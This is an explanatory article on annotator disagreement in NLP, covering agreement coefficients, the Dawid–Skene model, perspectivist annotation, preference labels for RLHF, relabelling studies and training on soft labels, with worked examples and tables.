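# Annotator disagreement as signal: perspectivist NLP, jury learning and preference-trained language models

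## What is annotator disagreement, and why was it treated as error?

Annotator disagreement occurs when people label the same item differently. The items may be comments, sentences or medical scans, and the people, called annotators or raters, may be experts, students or online workers paid for small tasks. Much of machine learning depends on their labels. For example, a program that flags abusive comments has usually learned from thousands of comments that annotators marked as abusive or harmless. For a long time, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, built such datasets on the assumption that every item has one correct label.

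Suppose five annotators read the comment "People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote." Three call it toxic and two do not. Majority voting gives each item the label that most of its annotators chose, so the dataset records "toxic", and a classifier learns from this comment exactly as it would from one that all five found toxic. The majority label doesn't show how many annotators disagreed or which ones. If the same two annotators dissent on hundreds of similar comments, nobody who downloads the dataset can find out. A soft label, 60 percent toxic and 40 percent not, would show the split but not which annotators chose each label. Disaggregated data preserve both by listing all five labels, ideally with an anonymous identifier for each annotator.

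### How a labelled dataset comes about

Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, list the typical steps of an annotation project in order: select texts, define the phenomenon of interest, write a labelling scheme with guidelines, have several people annotate, measure their agreement and merge their answers. The agreement check often covers only a small sample. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, describe the usual routine: a team revises the guidelines and repeats the trial until agreement is high enough, then has a single annotator label each item. Often more than 90 percent of the examples in a dataset have only one annotator each (Aroyo and Welty, 2015, *Truth Is a Lie*), so disagreement about them cannot appear.

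*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of how papers from 2018 to 2025 report their annotation, groups the ways of handling several labels for one item into six categories: majority vote, votes weighted by reliability, a ruling by an expert, a third annotator who breaks ties, discussion until consensus, and soft labels. Only soft labels preserve the disagreement. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) report in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* that majority voting is the most common choice, and they suspect it is popular because it is fast and cheap. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) calls majority voting a strong baseline against more elaborate methods, but notes that it assumes annotators are equally reliable and make errors at random.

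### What agreement coefficients count

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label, flatters them when one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator had assigned labels at random in the proportions they actually used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

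Two annotators, Anna and Ben, label the same 100 comments. Anna calls 10 of them toxic, and Ben calls 40 toxic, including all of Anna's 10. They agree on 70 comments, a rate of 0.70. The rate expected by chance is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.58, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.29.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from the other end, with observed disagreement Dₒ and the disagreement Dₑ expected by chance:

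α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Alpha accommodates any number of annotators and tolerates missing labels. It can also count 4 against 5 on a rating scale as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. Passonneau and Carpenter explain that kappa calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own label frequencies, while alpha uses the frequencies in everybody's pooled labels. Anna's and Ben's pooled labels are 25 percent toxic, so expected agreement is higher than for kappa, at about 0.63, and alpha is lower than kappa, at 0.20. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, treats the two coefficients as equivalent for two annotators with complete data on unordered categories, but this example shows that they can differ when the annotators use the labels at different rates.

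Neither number shows that Ben's 30 extra labels all differ in the same direction. He may be careless, or he may have a lower threshold for calling something toxic. James lists unclear instructions, poor training and the subjectivity of the task as possible reasons for low agreement, but the coefficient does not distinguish between them.

High agreement is also weak evidence of good labels. Passonneau and Carpenter observe that two annotators who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly. Skewed data can instead make the score misleadingly low. If 95 percent of the labels fall in one category, raw agreement of 90 percent yields a kappa of −0.05. Teams can also raise the score by tightening the guidelines until annotators have no room to differ. Aroyo and Welty cite instructions to assume that geographic relations never change. Annotators therefore had to treat a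 sentence about Monica Lewinsky going somewhere to escape the nation's capital as placing her in the capital.

Pay can have the same effect. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025, cites reports from crowdworkers that employers frown on subjective answers and refuse to pay for work that departs from the instructions. Some of the consensus in crowdsourced data may therefore come from workers guessing what the client wants.

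### The Dawid–Skene model

Voting gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a remedy in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, long before crowdsourcing existed. They considered cases where several doctors take a history from the same patient and record different answers, with no known true answer to check them against.

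The model gives each item i one hidden true label. A parameter πₖ stands for the share of items whose true label is k. Each annotator j has an error table θⱼ, whose entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that this annotator gives label l to an item whose true label is k. A perfect annotator has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Given the true label, annotators answer independently of one another. If yᵢⱼ is the label that annotator j gave to item i, the likelihood of the whole dataset is

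L(π, θ) = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

where the last product runs over the annotators who labelled item i.

The true labels and the annotators' error tables are both unknown at the start, so the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between estimating each from the other. It begins with a rough guess at the true labels, for which the vote shares will do, and fills in each annotator's error table by counting against that guess. It then applies Bayes's rule to the tables to recompute the probability of each true label, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

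Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case with two categories, in which category 1 accounts for 20 percent of items and category 2 for 80 percent. Three annotators label one item:

| Annotator | Label given | Probability of that label if the truth is 1 | Probability of that label if the truth is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Second | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Third | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

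Multiplying the numbers in each column together and by the category's share gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768 for category 2. After rescaling, category 2 has a probability of 89 percent, although two of the three annotators voted for category 1, because category 2 is four times as common and both of those annotators often choose category 1 by mistake.

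This improves on majority voting, provided that each item has a true label. The formula assumes that it does. The sum over possible true labels is outside the product over annotators, so everyone who labelled an item is judged against the same k. If two annotators give different labels, at least one must therefore be wrong. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, likewise conclude that this whole family of models treats disagreement as the unreliability of annotators, never as ambiguity in the item.

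Suppose, in the case of the toxic comment, that both labels are equally common and every annotator is right 70 percent of the time. If three of five annotators call the comment toxic, the model gives that label a probability of 70 percent. If thirty of fifty do, the probability rises above 99.9 percent. The share of annotators who call the comment toxic is 60 percent in both cases, but the second result implies that the other twenty are almost certainly wrong. This is appropriate for a fact about a patient, which more observers should settle, but when people hold different views, more annotators only give a more precise measure of how divided they are.

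Consistent differences of opinion between annotators are also counted as error, where they look like bias. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that the word "bias" itself did harm. If the average label is treated as the truth, an annotator whose labels are far from it is biased in the statistical sense, and researchers went from there to treating such annotators as prejudiced. But an annotator who disagrees with the others may belong to the group that a comment attacks, and may understand the comment better than they do.

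### From noise to signal

Researchers first questioned the idea of a single correct label in work on ambiguous language, well before they did so in work on toxicity. In *The Reliability of Anaphoric Annotation, Reconsidered*, Poesio and Artstein (2005) had eighteen students mark what the pronouns and noun phrases in a dialogue about railway freight referred to. One speaker reports that a boxcar has a bad wheel and that "they're gonna start fixing that at midnight", where "that" could be the wheel or the boxcar. Researchers generally blamed such disagreements on a faulty labelling scheme and thought a better one would remove them, but Poesio and Artstein argued that the text itself was ambiguous.

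The eighteen student annotators could mark more than one reading of an expression. In the first half of the dialogue, at least one of them did so for 15 of the 72 expressions, but together they used the option only 55 times in nearly 1,300 judgments. Comparing several readers' interpretations may therefore be a better way to find ambiguous passages than asking one reader to report doubts.

Aroyo and Welty broadened the objection into a critique of what they called seven myths of annotation, including the beliefs that each example has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad and that experts label better. In their study, annotators named the relation between two terms in medical sentences. Every annotator chose "treats" for a sentence describing antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus, but they disagreed about one describing the use of DDT against the insects that carry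 typhus while antibiotics were in short supply. The amount of disagreement thus measured how clearly a sentence expressed a relation, which a majority label would have hidden. Experts were no more accurate than the crowd overall (0.79 against 0.81), partly because they marked relations that they knew to be true but that the sentence did not state.

Aroyo and Welty also claimed that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. This claim is stronger than their experiments require, and it conflicts with their procedure, because they still classed workers as low quality if they constantly differed from the crowd and agreed with no one else.

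The name "perspectivism" and an organised movement came later. Frenda and colleagues circulated the Perspectivist Data Manifesto, an online call for researchers to stop publishing datasets with only aggregated labels, promote perspectivist methods among colleagues, and send in links to literature and disaggregated datasets. They collected replies over about six months in 2022. NLPerspectives, the first workshop on the subject, aimed to extend the resulting collection of datasets that same year.

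Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objected to the word "disagreement" because it implies that the annotators' views cannot all hold. She proposed "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels and reserved "error" for mistakes such as lapses of attention. In one of her examples, someone asks whether everything is okay and is told "I'm just mad at my agent". The reply could mean yes or no, so an annotator who picks either has not made an error. The next section takes up the empirical question of how much of the variation in real datasets is error.

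Perspectivism, as researchers now use the term, is the view that datasets and models should preserve differing human judgments where a task admits more than one valid answer. In a paper first posted in 2021, Cabitza and colleagues distinguish two degrees of it. Under weak perspectivism, researchers gather many judgments on each item but may then reduce them to one label, even by a vote. Strong perspectivism requires keeping all the labels when training or testing the model. A project that collects five opinions on whether a comment is toxic and publishes only the label "toxic" can therefore still count as weakly perspectivist.

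Usage has since shifted a little, and *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) reserves "strong" for work in which the model's output also represents several perspectives. Cabitza and colleagues also apply the idea to questions that are not matters of taste, such as medical diagnosis. In a study where 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, no radiologist agreed with the majority decision in more than 89 percent of cases, so the labels treated as correct did not fully match any one expert's diagnoses.

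Aggregation can still be appropriate, depending on a project's aim. Röttger and colleagues (2022), cited by Frenda and colleagues, distinguished prescriptive annotation, which aims for labels that apply one fixed policy, from descriptive annotation, which aims to record what different people think. If a moderator ignores the platform's rule, the resulting label is an error in prescriptive annotation but may be good data in descriptive annotation.

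### Preferences are labels too

Chatbots also learn from annotators, but in a different format. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see a prompt with two or more responses from a language model and indicate which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores responses and should give preferred ones higher scores. They then adjust the language model to produce responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, uses the comparisons without a separate reward model to make preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

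In both methods, the item is a pair of texts, and the label is a judgment such as "response A is better than response B". If three raters prefer A and two prefer B, and the training file lists A as "chosen" and B as "rejected", the developer has taken a majority vote.

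## How much disagreement is more than error?

Keeping every annotator's label is useful only if some of the differences between labels are more than mistakes. The share that are varies by task. Many of the most detailed measurements come from natural language inference (NLI), in which annotators read one sentence (the premise) and decide whether a second (the hypothesis) follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Dataset builders usually assumed that these questions have one right answer, so lasting disagreement about them is harder to attribute to taste than disagreement about toxicity.

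### Where disagreement comes from

Xu and Jurgens trace disagreement to the text, the task and the annotator. A text may lack context or allow two readings. A task may have vague instructions, or a rating scale so fine that people who agree a comment is toxic still rate it differently. Annotators have different values and knowledge, sometimes reflect the outlook of a group they belong to, and can be tired or careless. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) lists ten causes for NLI alone. One is a loose relation between words, as when readers must decide whether "technological advances" include advances in electronics.

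The wording of the task can change the labels even when the items stay the same. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which annotators judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. Annotators were less likely to say that an outfit broke the code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited.

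Some of this variation is systematic: it recurs when the same person, or a similar group of people, labels similar items. Ben, who called 40 of 100 comments toxic in the earlier example, may have a low threshold for toxicity that would also show in his next hundred labels, so a model could learn it. If he clicked the wrong button, nothing about him or the comment predicts the error. Systematic variation isn't always valid, however, since an annotator who misreads an instruction the same way every time is predictable but still wrong.

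Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put these sources into one formula. The label that annotator j gives to item i on occasion t depends on several parts:

yᵢⱼₜ ~ f(μᵢ + δᵢⱼ, βᵢ, ρⱼ, σᵢⱼₜ)

Here μᵢ is the reading of item i that people share, and δᵢⱼ is how annotator j's reading departs from it. The item's difficulty is βᵢ, the annotator's general habits are ρⱼ, and σᵢⱼₜ covers anything specific to the occasion, such as a lapse of attention. The Dawid–Skene model has no δᵢⱼ because it assumes one true label for everyone. If each person labels each item only once, δᵢⱼ and σᵢⱼₜ are impossible to tell apart, because a dissenting label could be a considered reading or a slip. Researchers have tried to separate them by collecting more labels, asking for reasons, and asking the same people again.

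### Does disagreement persist with more labels?

If raters differ only through random error around one right answer, their ratings should cluster around that answer as more of them take part. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, using 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets. Fifty crowdworkers rated each pair on a slider from −50 (the hypothesis is definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). After removing unreliable workers and rescaling the scores because workers used the slider differently, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

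For each pair, they set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest. The first was a single bell curve, the shape they expected from noise around one answer, and the second was a mixture that could use several curves. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings. For most pairs, a single curve was enough. For 20 percent, the mixture included a second curve with more than a fifth of the total weight, and extra curves seldom made the predictions worse. On one pair, raters disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. The 20 percent is only a rough count of pairs on which raters split into two groups, since two curves can also fit a single lopsided cluster better than one can.

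Raters might split because short sentences leave them to imagine the missing details. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski therefore compared judgments about single words, whole sentences and full paragraphs. Variance rose with context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Fatigue could explain the wider spread, but random inattention shouldn't produce separate clusters, and the mixture's advantage over the single curve also grew between words and sentences. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) suggests, without testing the idea, that some disagreement persists because annotators work alone, and that they would reach a consensus if they could tell each other what situation they had imagined.

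Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, went further and collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 3,113 items from two standard NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI, on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. Two of these items show why five labels are too few:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Five original labels | 100 new labels |
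|---|---|---|---|
| A woman sits on a bench wearing headphones | She is listening to music | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |
| A person glides with a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety with it | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |

The two items had identical original votes. On the headphones item, nearly everyone in the crowd rejected the original majority label and agreed on another, while on the parachute item the crowd split evenly. The majority label changed for 25 percent of the selected SNLI items and 32 percent of the selected MNLI items. Because Nie and colleagues selected items with low agreement, these changes affect only about 4 percent of the full SNLI evaluation set and 5 percent of the full MNLI set.

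They also had a separate group of annotators supply another 100 labels per item for samples of 200 items. On a scale where 0 means identical proportions and 1 means no overlap, the two groups' answers were 0.04 to 0.07 apart on average, whereas a guess that gave every label an equal share was 0.30 to 0.38 away. The proportions are therefore reproducible, and a model could learn them. But reproducible answers can still be wrong, since a trick question draws the same wrong answers from any large group. An even split can also mean either that half the people always choose entailment or that everyone wavers. Collecting more labels from new people can't show whether the answers are wrong or which kind of split produced them.

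### Can annotators recognise their own errors?

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate mistakes from valid variation by asking annotators for reasons. Four annotators labelled 500 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, choosing one or more labels for each and writing a one-sentence explanation for every choice. At least a month later, the same four judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, across all 1,933 pairs of labels and explanations, including their own, with names removed. The study counted a label as an error if no annotator who had chosen it still approved their own explanation.

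In one item from the dataset, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, apparently mistaking cents for dollars, and all four annotators later rejected the explanation for that label. Two chose neutral because the premise gives no upper limit, and everyone accepted that reason. The fourth chose contradiction and later withdrew it, although two of the other three found it reasonable. The contradiction label is therefore an error if the annotator who chose it decides, but valid if the others vote.

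Annotators confirmed 89 percent of their own explanations. Of the 878 distinct labels on the 500 items, 129 (about 15 percent) lost all support from the annotators who had given them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors on 188 items (37.6 percent). This larger figure must include items where one annotator withdrew an explanation while another stood by the same label.

Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after annotators removed their own errors, and to 0.69 when only the labels that most colleagues accepted were kept. The second increase is partly a result of the method, because removing labels that colleagues reject leaves the ones they share. The average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50 after self-checking and to 1.28 after checking by colleagues. Errors were common on these contentious items, but removing them still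 left some items with more than one label.

In this method, annotators saw one another's reasons before judging their own, so some withdrawals may reflect persuasion rather than the discovery of a mistake. Someone with a stable misunderstanding would approve the same bad explanation twice, so the method would miss the error. Annotators can also agree on a label for different reasons. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe found this on about 13 percent of items.

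### Do people agree with themselves?

Disagreement between people is usually easier to interpret if each person would give the same answer again, but researchers rarely check this. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched more than 80,000 NLP publications for *Consistency is Key* (first posted in 2023, revised in 2025) and found 56 that reported how consistently annotators relabelled the same items.

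They then ran their own test on 50 items from each of four tasks, choosing items that earlier annotators had disagreed about. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled all 200 items, then labelled them again two weeks later. In the anaphora task, the crowdworkers judged whether an expression refers to something, which the "it" in "it is raining" does not.

| Task | Agreement between two people | Agreement with oneself |
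|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Entailment (NLI) | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

On contentious texts, people changed their own answer on about 26 percent of items and differed from another person on about 33 percent, so they disagreed with themselves more than three quarters as often as with someone else. For offensive language, which has two possible labels, self-agreement would be 74 percent if each person gave their usual answer about 85 percent of the time. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), an earlier study of hate speech, found nearly the same self-agreement, 74.5 percent. In a small recent check, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelling a rhetorical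 device in research papers gave the same label to 61 and 67 of 80 items the second time.

These results imply a limit on how well any model can predict one person's labels, but they don't mean that a quarter of all labels are errors. A careful reader who is torn between two interpretations may choose one today and the other two weeks later. A soft label can represent that uncertainty, although no model of the individual could predict which interpretation they will choose next.

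Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use annotators' consistency to diagnose the cause of disagreement. If people disagree with one another but not with themselves, the item should be subjective. If they also disagree with themselves, it should be ambiguous or difficult. To test this, two researchers independently classified the items, but they often disagreed (their kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks), and the final classification had no significant relation to either kind of agreement. The experiment was small, with sixteen annotators, but its results do not support the diagnosis.

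Chew and colleagues studied the same problem by fitting statistical models to VariErr, and their result depended on how they defined the truth. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, error rates varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the log-odds scale). When they instead judged labels by each annotator's later verdict on their own explanation, error rates hardly varied between items (0.05) but varied greatly between annotators (1.19). They conclude that assuming stable differences between people describes this dataset better than assuming a single truth.

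Four annotators provide only weak evidence for that conclusion, and the 1.19 may partly reflect how self-critical each one was. A separate analysis of the same four, *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), does find that they used the three labels in different proportions and wrote explanations in recognisable ways. But as Chew and colleagues acknowledge, two people can also agree regularly because they share a faulty shortcut.

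### When is a differing label an error?

The answer depends partly on what the labels are for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger and colleagues (2022) urge dataset creators to choose openly between descriptive annotation, which records annotators' opinions, and prescriptive annotation, which applies one policy.

In one example, three of five annotators called the comment "People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote" toxic. If they were asked "Do you find this comment toxic?", all five answers are correct reports of opinion, and the 60–40 split reflects a real difference between the annotators. If they were instead asked to apply a platform's policy of marking any comment that says someone should lose a civil right, the two dissenting labels are errors, whatever those annotators think of the policy, and a moderation system trained on them would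 apply the policy less accurately.

Even in prescriptive annotation, disagreement can come from an unclear policy rather than annotator error. If a policy banned only attacks on protected groups, careful annotators could still disagree about whether "people like you" refers to such a group, and the policy would need rewriting. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they applied to which text. Without that record, a developer can't easily tell whether an annotator misapplied a rule or the rule was unclear.

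### Criticisms of perspectivism

Fleisig and colleagues support the perspectivist turn but argue that it removes a safeguard that has no established replacement. If dissent may be valid, low agreement with others no longer identifies careless workers. They suggest qualification rounds, checks of self-agreement and control items on which nobody could reasonably disagree. For ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues used such controls and blocked workers who scored below 75 percent on them. They chose items on which more than 95 percent of an earlier crowd had agreed, so this filter also relies on consensus, though only in easy cases. Self-agreement is a weaker filter. All sixteen annotators in the relabelling experiment had self-agreement between 67.5 and 81.5 percent, and a strict threshold could exclude people for being unsure about unclear texts.

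Perspectivist researchers also tend not to state how much disagreement they will accept. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which an annotator may reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". With hate speech, deciding which labels are reasonable is a moral judgment, and researchers must also decide whose views count. Fleisig and colleagues recommend that researchers state both decisions before labelling begins. Researchers might, for instance, consult only doctors on a medical question but every member of a community on its rules. The objection applies at least as much to majority voting, which gives equal weight to everyone who happened to sign up. Researchers who use it seldom present this as a choice.

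*What Does Perspectivism Mean?* (Valette, 2024) examines annotation as managed labour and places perspectivism within the history of automating that work. Xu and Jurgens cite Valette for the concern that detailed labelling schemes may inflate disagreement because poor working conditions make annotators less consistent. The main NLI studies give some reason to take this concern seriously. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski paid 30 cents for 20 judgments, and ChaosNLI's workers spent a median of 10 to 13 seconds on each item.

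Annotators are still inconsistent under better conditions. VariErr's annotators spent about three minutes on each item in the first round and still failed to confirm 11 percent of their own explanations. Abercrombie and colleagues paid above the living wage and still found that a quarter of answers changed. Neither team varied pay or pace, so their results can't show how much disagreement worse conditions add.

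Rushed annotators can also produce systematic variation. A worker who always picks the middle of a scale to save time is consistent, so repeat labelling would not expose the habit, and a model trained on those labels would learn it as if it were an opinion. Control items with clear answers at the ends of the scale would be more likely to reveal it.

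## How can a model learn from the spread of labels?

The simplest way to keep disagreement in training is to train the classifier on a soft label, the share of annotators who chose each answer, instead of the majority label. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023), a competition on learning from disagreement, provided several datasets with both kinds of label. In one, annotators split three to two over whether a tweet was offensive for almost 30 percent of the tweets, partly because the dataset's creators looked for tweets likely to divide people. One such tweet reads "This is why so many people think Germans are the worst tourist."

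### The loss against a soft label

A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and training adjusts the classifier to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the probabilities move away from the target. With soft labels, the usual loss is cross-entropy:

L = − Σ_c p(c) ln q(c)

Here p(c) is the share of annotators who chose label c, and q(c) is the model's probability for it. If training uses only the majority label, p(c) is 1 for that label and 0 for the others, so the loss is −ln q(c) for the majority label.

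If three of five annotators call a comment toxic and the model gives "toxic" a probability of q, the cross-entropy loss is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). The loss is lowest at q = 0.6, the only point where its slope, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero.

| Predicted probability of "toxic" | Loss against the soft label | Loss against the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.511 |
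| 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.010 |

A neural network usually computes the predicted probability q from an unbounded score. The gradient of the loss with respect to that score is q − 0.6 for the soft label and q − 1 for the majority label. The soft-label gradient is zero when q reaches 0.6, but the majority-label gradient never quite reaches zero, so each further pass over this comment pushes q closer to 1.

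Even the best prediction has a loss of 0.673, the entropy of the votes, which measures how divided they are. Subtracting this entropy from the loss gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another common loss. Because the entropy doesn't depend on the model, both losses have the same gradient.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) derived this loss in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* from the goal of predicting labels not yet collected. If the next reader will call the comment toxic with probability 0.6, the expected loss on that reader's answer is the cross-entropy above. The majority label would be the right target only if every reader gave the same answer.

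### Separate votes and label smoothing

A developer can get the same result without computing any shares. In repeated labelling, the comment appears in the training data five times, three times as "toxic" and twice as "not toxic". The average loss over the five copies is

(1/5) × [3 × (−ln q) + 2 × (−ln(1 − q))] = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

which is the soft-label loss again, with the same gradient. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, note this equivalence, but it requires every item to have equal weight. If every vote counts equally instead, an item with fifty votes has ten times the influence of an item with five. This can matter a great deal. In one dataset used by Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Disagreement*, a survey and comparison of methods, half the words had five labels or fewer, while some had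 177.

Training can also turn out differently because a network learns from small batches, and the five copies of an item are rarely in the same batch. Kurniawan and colleagues found that repeated labelling did better than soft labels with a large language model on two of their datasets, and worse with a smaller model on an Arabic one. Repeated labelling also takes more computation, since 100 labels per item make the training set 100 times larger.

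Label smoothing looks similar to soft labelling but uses no information about annotators. It takes a fixed amount of probability from the chosen label and spreads it equally across all labels. With two labels and an amount of 0.1, the target for "toxic" becomes 0.95, whether all five annotators called the comment toxic or only three did. The soft labels would be 1 and 0.6. Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues explain in *Beyond Black & White* (2021) that smoothing makes a model less confident on every item, whereas soft labels reduce its confidence only on unclear ones.

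### Tests on images and grammar

Peterson and colleagues tested soft labels on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. They had 2,571 crowdworkers label its 10,000 test images and collected about 51 judgments per image. They trained eight kinds of image-recognition network on each image's vote shares and, for comparison, on the standard single labels.

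On 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images, training on soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 percent. The gain was larger on images less like the training data. On the least similar test set, where the "horse" category included zebras, accuracy rose from 49.4 to 51.4 percent and cross-entropy fell from 2.9 to 1.8. In the main experiment, networks trained on soft labels were also much less confident when they were wrong.

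As a control, Peterson and colleagues also trained networks on targets that gave every image in a category the same average spread of labels. With one network, DenseNet, image-specific soft labels matched human votes better than the category averages did (a cross-entropy of 0.32 against 0.39), but on a new set of similar photographs the two performed about equally (0.40 against 0.42). With another, PyramidNet, the category averages did slightly better on the new photographs. Much of the benefit of soft labels on new images may therefore come from learning which categories people tend to confuse, and less from how they disagreed about a particular image.

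Fornaciari and colleagues brought soft labels to language tasks as an auxiliary training target. Their network predicted a single correct label, as usual, but also had a second output that predicted the soft label. Training minimised the sum of the two losses. The second output was there only to improve what the network learned for the first.

The auxiliary task raised accuracy in tagging words in tweets by part of speech from 85.7 to as much as 86.8 percent. On a second task, deciding whether a proposed stem belongs to a word, it raised accuracy from 73.6 to as much as 77.1 percent. The F1 score on the stem task, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 57.6 to 58.4 with one version of the auxiliary loss but fell below 56 with the other two. Fornaciari and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but only accuracy improved consistently.

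They also replaced the correct labels in the main task with majority votes from the same annotators, to check that the soft labels were not simply a second source of data. Accuracy still improved, so the gain does not depend on having extra annotators, although a soft label contains more information than the majority vote computed from it.

### Where soft labels did not help

Uma and colleagues ran the broadest early comparison, testing 16 ways of using annotators' votes on six datasets. Five of the datasets had expert labels for training, which served as another baseline. They scored each model by its accuracy against the experts' labels and by the cross-entropy between its predictions and the annotators' soft labels (lower is better). In the table, "old or new" is the task of deciding whether a phrase refers to something already mentioned.

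| Task | Accuracy, expert labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Cross-entropy, expert labels | Cross-entropy, majority labels | Cross-entropy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 89.1 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 3.35 | 2.58 | 1.36 |
| Old or new | – | 90.7 | 92.9 | – | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Medical relations | 84.9 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Entailment | 61.4 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
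| Scenes (LabelMe) | 97.2 | 80.2 | 84.7 | 5.16 | 3.07 | 1.64 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10H) | 65.6 | 65.3 | 66.5 | 2.61 | 2.63 | 1.11 |

Models trained on soft labels predicted the annotators' votes better than models trained on majority or expert labels on every dataset. But training on expert labels was far better at reproducing the experts' answers for part-of-speech tagging, medical relations and scenes. For scenes, this advantage may be due more to the label categories than to the training method. The categories included "street", "inside city" and "tall building", and many photographs fit all three. A model trained on the experts' labels can learn which one the experts tended to pick. When Uma and colleagues merged the overlapping categories, majority votes matched the experts 95 percent of the time, an increase of 18 percentage points.

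Most developers with crowdsourced data have no expert labels, so the comparison with majority labels matters more to them. Soft labels score higher than majority labels on all six datasets in the table, but this overstates their advantage because Uma and colleagues tried several ways of turning votes into probabilities and reported the best one for each dataset. With plain vote shares, soft labels were level with majority labels on the old-or-new task and slightly worse on entailment (60.2 against 60.7 percent).

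In the old-or-new task, most disagreement was error, and many conflicts came from a faulty interface that had marked the wrong phrases. Soft labels helped only after a Dawid–Skene-style model had estimated each annotator's reliability and removed much of the disagreement, and single labels from that same model worked just as well. On the entailment dataset, which has only 800 items, the trained model's uncertainty had almost no correlation (0.06) with the annotators'.

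Softmax was the best way to convert votes into probabilities for part-of-speech tagging and scenes. It exponentiates the vote counts before rescaling them, which leaves some probability for labels that nobody chose. In one tweet, five annotators split over the word "this", and none chose the experts' answer, determiner. Softmax gives that answer a probability of 4 percent, compared with zero under a plain vote share. *Aggregating Soft Labels from Crowd Annotations Improves Uncertainty Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (2022) proposes new ways to aggregate soft labels and reports more consistent results on data unlike the training set.

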